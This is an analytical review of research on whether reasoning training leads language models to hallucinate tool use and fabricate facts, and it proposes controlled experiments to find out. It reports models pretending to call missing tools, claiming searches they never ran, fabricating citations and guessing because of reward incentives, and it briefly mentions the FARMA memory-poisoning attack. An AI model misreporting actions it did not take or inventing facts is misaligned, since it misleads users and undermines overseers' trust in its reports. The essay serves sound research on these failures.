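The strongest evidence that training models to reason makes them pretend to take actions more often comes from Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*. They wrote requests that a model could answer only with a particular tool, such as one that gives the current time in a named village, and withheld that tool. They ran two tests of 296 requests each, one with no tools and one with only an irrelevant tool. The right response was to acknowledge that the necessary tool was missing.

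DeepSeek-R1 judged a response to be a hallucination if the model called or claimed to have a missing tool, made up a tool, used the irrelevant one, or answered the question directly. These failures differ. A model that calls a missing tool may still be waiting for a result, but if it also invents the tool's output, it has fabricated both an action and a fact. In the second test, the standard instructions told the model that it needed to call functions, so some of the wrong calls may have come from following them.

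Yin and colleagues compared eight pairs of models or settings, and the one with more reasoning had a higher hallucination rate on both tests every time. Most of the pairs involve separately trained models, which may differ in many ways. Two pairs use the same weights with thinking off and on:

| Model | No tools, thinking off → on | Irrelevant tool, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
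| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |

Only the change for Qwen3-8B with an irrelevant tool is clearly larger than chance would produce. Qwen3-8B's increase with no tools was four requests out of 296.

The effect was much larger in the training experiment. Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools, with the same data and reward. One version called tools directly, while the other had to write a trace first.

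| Training | Hallucinations, no tools | Hallucinations, irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Tool use without a trace | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Tool use after a trace | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

This is close to a controlled test of whether learning to reason before acting leads a model to invent actions. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely associated with the reasoning step, rather than with reinforcement learning in general. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the increase, since its scores on two instruction-following tests fell by less than 3 points and it did better on a separate tool-use test.

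But the version with traces also learned the task better: its score rose by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the other version. A model that has learned more strongly that calling tools earns a reward may call them more readily when they are missing, whatever it writes in its trace. Yin and colleagues saved checkpoints throughout training in their main experiment, so they could compare the two versions at a point where both scored about 0.28. If the version with traces still invented far more tools, better learning of the task wouldn't explain the difference.

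The reward could also cause both the trace habits and the fabricated answers. The training tasks all came with the tools needed to solve them, so training never rewarded the model for declining. Hallucinations also increased when the researchers trained the model on grade-school maths without tools. They infer that reinforcing reasoning teaches a model to fill gaps with plausible content. But training on maths problems with definite answers also never rewards a model for reporting that it lacks something, so a reward for guessing would explain this result equally well.

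The researchers trained the model with the 90.2% rate to prefer admitting that a tool was missing over inventing one. Its rate fell to 55.8%, but its score on the original task also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. Simply instructing the model not to use tools it hadn't been given lowered the rate only to 87.5%.

None of these comparisons tests whether an action pretended in the trace carries over into the answer. A first step would be to leave the trace empty when running the model trained to write traces. If it still invented tools in most responses, training would have changed how the model acts even without a trace. If it went back to admitting that the tools were missing, the traces would be the more likely cause, although an empty trace would be unfamiliar to a model that had always written one.

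## How the tests compare and which experiments are missing

Yin and colleagues varied whether a model learned to write a trace before acting, but not whether the trace was true. Other experiments on fabrication leave similar gaps. The table lists the main experiments and shows which of the four explanations each result bears on: the trace, missing knowledge, the answer stage or an earlier leaning.

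| Experiment | What changed | What stayed the same | Factual claims? | Which explanation it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues, audit | Nothing; graders sorted existing traces | Model and question | Yes | The trace, missing knowledge or an earlier leaning |
| Gekhman and colleagues, fact lists | Recalled facts or meaningless text | Model, question and approximate length | Yes, true and false mixed | The trace |
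| Lu and colleagues | One false claim corrected | The trace before the edit | Yes | The trace or missing knowledge |
| Von Recum and colleagues | One false statement planted | Model, problem and earlier trace | Mathematical | The trace |
| *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* | A reason and an order planted | Model and request | Mostly instructions | The trace |
| Ou | Internal state while reading the request | Wording of the request | About the request only | An earlier leaning |
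| Ma and colleagues | Choice of words | Model and image | Objects in images | The trace or the answer stage |
| Zhao and colleagues | Amount of thinking | Model and questions | Yes | The trace or willingness to answer |
| Bhambri and colleagues | Facts in the training traces | Training questions and answers | Yes, from a supplied text | The trace |
| Atmakuru and Goyal | Whether training rewarded a false claim | Model and type of recall test | Yes | An earlier leaning, learned from old traces |
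| Nie and colleagues | Reward for sentences in the trace | Starting model and questions | Yes, from documents | The trace or the answer stage |
| Li, Krishnan and Padman | Repeated objections from the user | Model and question | Multiple choice | The answer stage |
| Yin and colleagues | Whether training included a trace | Data and reward | Actions | The trace or a reward for acting |

None of these experiments counts fabricated answers after changing only whether a factual claim is true, on questions the model sometimes gets right. Most of those that use factual questions change several things at once or lack a control, and the most tightly controlled one uses maths.

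### Why the results disagree

Inserted falsehoods did little harm in maths problems, but an inserted instruction usually made the model leave Einstein off a list. Correcting reasoning traces on factual questions mostly failed to fix the answer, yet lists of recalled facts improved answers considerably. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in whether the model could check the claim, which questions the researchers chose, and who wrote the inserted text.

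A model can check a false statement against a maths problem, but not against the lighthouse question.

Whether the answer uses the statement also matters. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* compared two kinds of false statement within the same traces. Some traces draft part of the answer in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. In one model, Chem-R, replacing the draft with a wrong structure turned 11.4% of correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 5.7% for false claims about functional groups. After further training, the figures were 31.9% and 1.8%. The model could consult the question in both cases, so the difference probably reflects how much the answer draws on each kind of statement. The effect was about as large when the draft contained only part of the answer, so the model wasn't just copying a finished answer.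 An invented date for the lighthouse is more like the draft, because the answer can reuse it directly.

The editing experiments also used few questions that a model gets right only some of the time, and an effect is most likely to appear on those questions. Pilot runs could find them, for example by selecting questions on which a model fabricates between 20% and 80% of the time. The experiment would then need fresh runs, because some questions will have fallen in that range only by chance, and their fabrication rates will move back toward their usual levels even without any edits.

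Inserted text can also disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to its truth. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested a model that decides whether to intervene in a situation. Cutting its reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. With the filler version as the control, the content of the reasoning still had a modest effect. Comparing an edited trace only with an untouched one can therefore overstate the importance of its content. Unfamiliar wording can lead to an underestimate instead, by making a planted falsehood easier to reject.

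### The criterion in Yu and colleagues' survey

In their survey, Yu and colleagues ask more broadly whether improving a model's reasoning makes it less reliable on facts. They checked whether any of 58 sources showed that one specified intervention improves reasoning while reducing factual reliability, and none did. Of these sources, 34 came from their collection of 312 papers and reports, and 24 came from a further search.

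The criterion uses two changes, each measured as the result with the intervention minus the result without it. ΔR is the change in reasoning ability and ΔF is the change in factual reliability, with higher scores better for both. An intervention has the harmful effect if:

ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F

The margins δ_R and δ_F are the smallest gain and loss that matter, and researchers must choose them before the test. Suppose both are 2 points. An intervention that raises a maths score by 5 points and lowers factual accuracy by 4 meets the definition. But if the confidence interval for the loss runs from 1 to 7 points, the true loss may be smaller than the margin, so the study hasn't established the effect.

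The comparison must also vary only the intervention being tested. Tests of the effect of thinking need to use the same checkpoint and settings throughout. Tests of the effect of training need to start from the same model and keep the rest of the training the same. Both need the same questions and graders. Researchers have to measure reasoning quality separately, because a longer trace or the label "reasoning model" doesn't show that the reasoning is better.

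Dropping the requirements about margins and confidence intervals still produced no positive case, so the field mainly lacks matched comparisons rather than careful statistics. Yu and colleagues stress that this leaves the question open and doesn't show that reasoning training is harmless. A positive case wouldn't settle the question about traces either, because an intervention could make facts less reliable by changing only how the model writes its answers.

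The survey also grades the evidence for the hypothesis that models reuse errors as "direct, single-setting". This grade rests on an attack called FARMA, which stores forged reasoning in an AI agent's memory for later use. The attack shows that reuse can happen, but not how often models reuse their own mistakes. The survey covers work available by 30 August 2026, so it predates the experiments by Atmakuru and Goyal and by Ou. Those experiments add evidence that false beliefs can persist, but neither tracks an ordinary false claim from a reasoning trace to that trace's final answer.

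Yu and colleagues propose planting supported, unsupported and refuted premises, varying whether something independent repairs them, and counting how often the model later uses them. A simpler version of this test could start with the facts a model recalls.

### Comparing true and false facts

Gekhman and colleagues came close to testing whether false statements cause fabricated answers, but their lists mixed true statements with false ones. No published study appears to have compared lists of true statements with matched lists of false ones.

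An experimenter could build the false list by collecting false claims from a model's own traces, and the true list by correcting each one. For example, "The harbour opened in 1859" might become "The harbour opened in 1857". The two sentences have the same length and style. They should also be about equally plausible, which the experimenter can check by measuring the probability the model assigns to each sentence given the question. Otherwise, the model might detect the errors and ignore the false list. Neither list should state the answer.

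The model would answer each question after the true list, after the false list and after neutral text of the same length. True statements about an unrelated town would probably be better neutral text than repeated filler, because they keep the style of the lists. These invented fabrication rates show why the neutral text is necessary:

| After true facts | After neutral text | After false facts | What it would show |
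|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 40% | True facts help, and false facts cause fabrications |
| 20% | 30% | 30% | True facts help, but false facts have no effect |
| 20% | 30% | 22% | Related facts help even when they are false |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | Neither kind has an effect |

Only the top row supports trace-carried fabrication. Without the neutral text, the second row would look like support too, because false facts would still do worse than true ones. The other three rows would count against trace-carried fabrication for this kind of claim.

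The experimenter should also separate false facts that suggest a particular wrong answer from those that don't. For example, a false claim that the harbour authority began collecting lighthouse fees in 1862 suggests a date, but a wrong name for the engineer doesn't. If only the first kind increased fabrication, the model would probably be using the false date rather than becoming less accurate in general.

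The experiment would have to be large, because the gap within questions in the earlier audit was probably only a few percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 33% would require about 3,800 independent answers after each kind of list. Repeated answers to the same question are not fully independent, although testing every question with every list would recover some precision.

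### Exchanging traces before and after reinforcement learning

Fact lists test particular claims, but they don't show whether training makes traces more harmful. To test that, an experimenter could save a model before and after reinforcement learning, have both versions write traces for the same questions, and then have each version answer from both sets of traces. The earlier version should already know how to write traces, because otherwise its unfamiliarity with the format could account for most of the difference.

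Suppose the fabrication rates are:

| | Old trace | New trace |
|---|---|---|
| Old model writes the answer | 20% | 30% |
| New model writes the answer | 23% | 34% |

In the notation used earlier, F(a, r) has the answering model first and the source of the trace second. The rise then divides as follows:

- total effect = F(1, 1) − F(0, 0) = 34 − 20 = 14 points
- trace-carried effect = F(0, 1) − F(0, 0) = 30 − 20 = 10 points
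- direct effect = F(1, 0) − F(0, 0) = 23 − 20 = 3 points
- interaction = F(1, 1) − F(0, 1) − F(1, 0) + F(0, 0) = 34 − 30 − 23 + 20 = 1 point

New traces add 10 points when the old model answers and 11 when the new one does, so the interaction is small. A larger interaction would make the division harder to interpret. For example, if the bottom-right figure were 45%, the new traces would add 10 points with the old model but 22 with the new one, and no single number would describe the effect of the trace.

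With 1,000 independent answers in each cell, the 10-point effect would have a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, putting it clearly above zero. The interaction would have a margin of more than 5 points, so an estimate of 1 point would be compatible with no interaction or a fairly large one.

Reliance on the trace can produce an interaction, and models differ widely in how much they rely on it. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) measured how much the probability of an answer fell when the researchers replaced the trace with another one. After reinforcement learning, the average fall was 0.84 to 0.92 in Qwen models and 0.34 to 0.46 in Gemma models.

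No published study appears to have swapped complete reasoning traces between a base model and its version after reinforcement learning, then counted factual fabrications. Some studies have swapped smaller pieces of text. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) swapped individual tokens in both directions between the two versions and measured accuracy. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the base model wrote most of each response, and the trained model supplied an average of 4.5% of the tokens.

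An answer stated in the trace would complicate the result. *Reasoning that Travels* gave models increasingly long portions of another model's trace and made them answer immediately. On difficult maths problems, in runs where the trace's writer was right and the receiver became right at some point, 94.5% of the receivers' first correct answers came after the trace had stated the answer. On questions that depended more on knowledge, 64.4% of first correct answers came before the trace stated the answer. An experimenter should therefore repeat the exchange with each trace cut just before it states an answer. The receiving model should also answer without further reasoning, or the "old trace" condition would include new reasoning.

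A high F(0, 1) could come from the false claims in the new traces or from something else in them. To tell which, the experimenter would need a second version of the new traces, with neutral statements in place of the false claims. If the old model fabricated 30% of answers from the original new traces but 21% from the neutral version, the false claims would be the likely cause. If it still fabricated 30%, something else in the traces would be responsible. If F(0, 1) stayed close to 20% while F(1, 0) approached 34%, the rise would come from the new model, whichever trace it read.

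Even that last result wouldn't fully rule out the old training traces as a cause of fabricated answers. If the new model had memorised a false date from one of those traces, as models did in Atmakuru and Goyal's experiment, the error would count towards the direct effect.

### Separating false sentences from a reward for guessing

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) designed questions to distinguish the effect of rewards from missing knowledge. Some asked for obscure but real citations, while others had no correct citation. A model that doesn't know the reference can't supply a real one in either case, so missing knowledge alone should lead to similar behaviour on both. A reward for fabrication could make the behaviour differ, because the two kinds of question have different honest answers.

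Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in models trained further, but the rise was not mainly where Naboulsi had predicted. Asking for citations raised fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in the further-trained models than in the base models. Naboulsi concludes that reward could be the cause, but so could learning to follow instructions. Researchers would have to change the reward during training to establish that it is responsible.

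*TruthRL* (2025) describes training experiments that do this, although they score answers rather than traces. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. If declining earns c and the model has a probability p of being right, guessing pays more when:

p − (1 − p) > c, or p > (1 + c) / 2

These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents available. I have worked out the share of attempted answers that were wrong from the published rates:

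| Reward for declining | Guessing pays above this chance of being right | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 32% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 24% |

Raising the reward for declining to answer from −1 to 0 halved the rate of wrong answers, without penalizing any sentence in the trace. This is good evidence that incentives to guess cause fabrication. It doesn't rule out a role for the trace, because the new reward could also have changed what the model wrote there.

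To separate the two influences, researchers could train six versions of one checkpoint. Two would have no penalty on the trace, two a penalty on false sentences, and two a placebo penalty on random sentences. Only one version in each pair would earn credit for declining. All six would use the same questions, amount of training and length limit, and the researchers would repeat each with several random seeds. Yu and colleagues likewise call for randomly assigned rewards, one starting checkpoint and multiple seeds.

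The placebo should penalise the same number of sentences as the real penalty, with similar positions and lengths. A purely random choice would often include false sentences, since Atmakuru and Goyal found that roughly 25–55% of the sentences in their models' traces contained a false claim. Choosing at random only from sentences with no detected falsehood would give a cleaner comparison, although penalising useful true statements could itself do some harm.

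If false statements in the trace cause fabricated answers, penalizing those statements should reduce fabrication more than the placebo does, at a similar rate of answering. This effect may appear only when the model earns credit for declining to answer. Without that credit, the model still gains by guessing a date even if its trace contains no false one, so finding no effect would be weak evidence against the trace as the cause. If the real penalty did no better than the placebo even with credit, while credit alone greatly reduced fabrication, the incentive to guess would be the better explanation. If the real penalty did do better, exchanging traces between the trained versions of the model would show how much of the benefit came through the trace.

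Parts of this experiment already exist. Ren and colleagues' comparisons lack both a placebo and a version that penalises declining without rewarding true facts. *TruthRL* includes a variant that also rewards the quality of reasoning, but rewarding answers alone generally worked better. *REIN* (2026) combines rewards for correct answers, appropriate refusals and accurate judgements of whether a draft answer is reliable.

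The reward for declining to answer needs to be set carefully, because a model that almost always declines would fabricate almost nothing but would also be almost useless. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a reward of just 0.05 for declining led a search agent to decline 99.9% of the time when its reinforcement learning started from scratch.

The definition of a fabricated claim can also determine the result. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* describes further training for Chem-R in which a correct answer received its accuracy reward only if the trace contained no fabricated claims. The share of fabricated claims fell from 22.6% to 4.3%, with no measurable loss of performance. On most tasks, however, a claimed functional group counted as fabricated only if it was also missing from the molecule in the model's answer. The measure therefore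 left out invented groups that reached the answer, which are the cases that matter most for testing whether fabrications carry over from the trace, so the result doesn't show that fabrications had little effect on the answers.

### Removing actions the model never took

No published experiment seems to have removed pretended actions from traces to see whether they also disappear from answers.

Take the earlier example of a model that has no search tool but claims to have searched the county archive. An experimenter could vary that sentence between runs and let the model continue:

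| Sentence in the trace | Claims a search? | Gives the date? |
|---|---|---|
| "I searched the county archive and found 1862." | Yes | Yes |
| "I searched the county archive." | Yes | No |
| "The year 1862 comes to mind." | No | Yes |
| "The question is about a lighthouse." | No | No |

The experimenter would record separately whether the answer claims a search and whether it gives 1862. If answers claimed a search mainly after the top two sentences, the false claim would be coming from the trace. If they claimed one equally often after all four, the model would probably tend to cite invented searches regardless of its trace.

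As in Macar and colleagues' study, the experimenter would need to resample until the search stayed out of the trace, and resample the control versions the same way. The experiment also requires traces researchers can read and edit, so it would need an open model or a developer's cooperation.

Some apparent pretences come from the software around the model. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 wrong runs by proprietary models in which no tool ran. In 462 of them, the model had requested a tool and given a final answer in the same output. The software prioritised the final answer and ended the run before calling the tool, so the answer contained a result that the model had only expected. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, made tool calls in 61% of runs with this software and 93.5% with its native tool-calling system. Experimenters should analyse such runs separately,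 because pausing the model after its request would have given it a real result to report.
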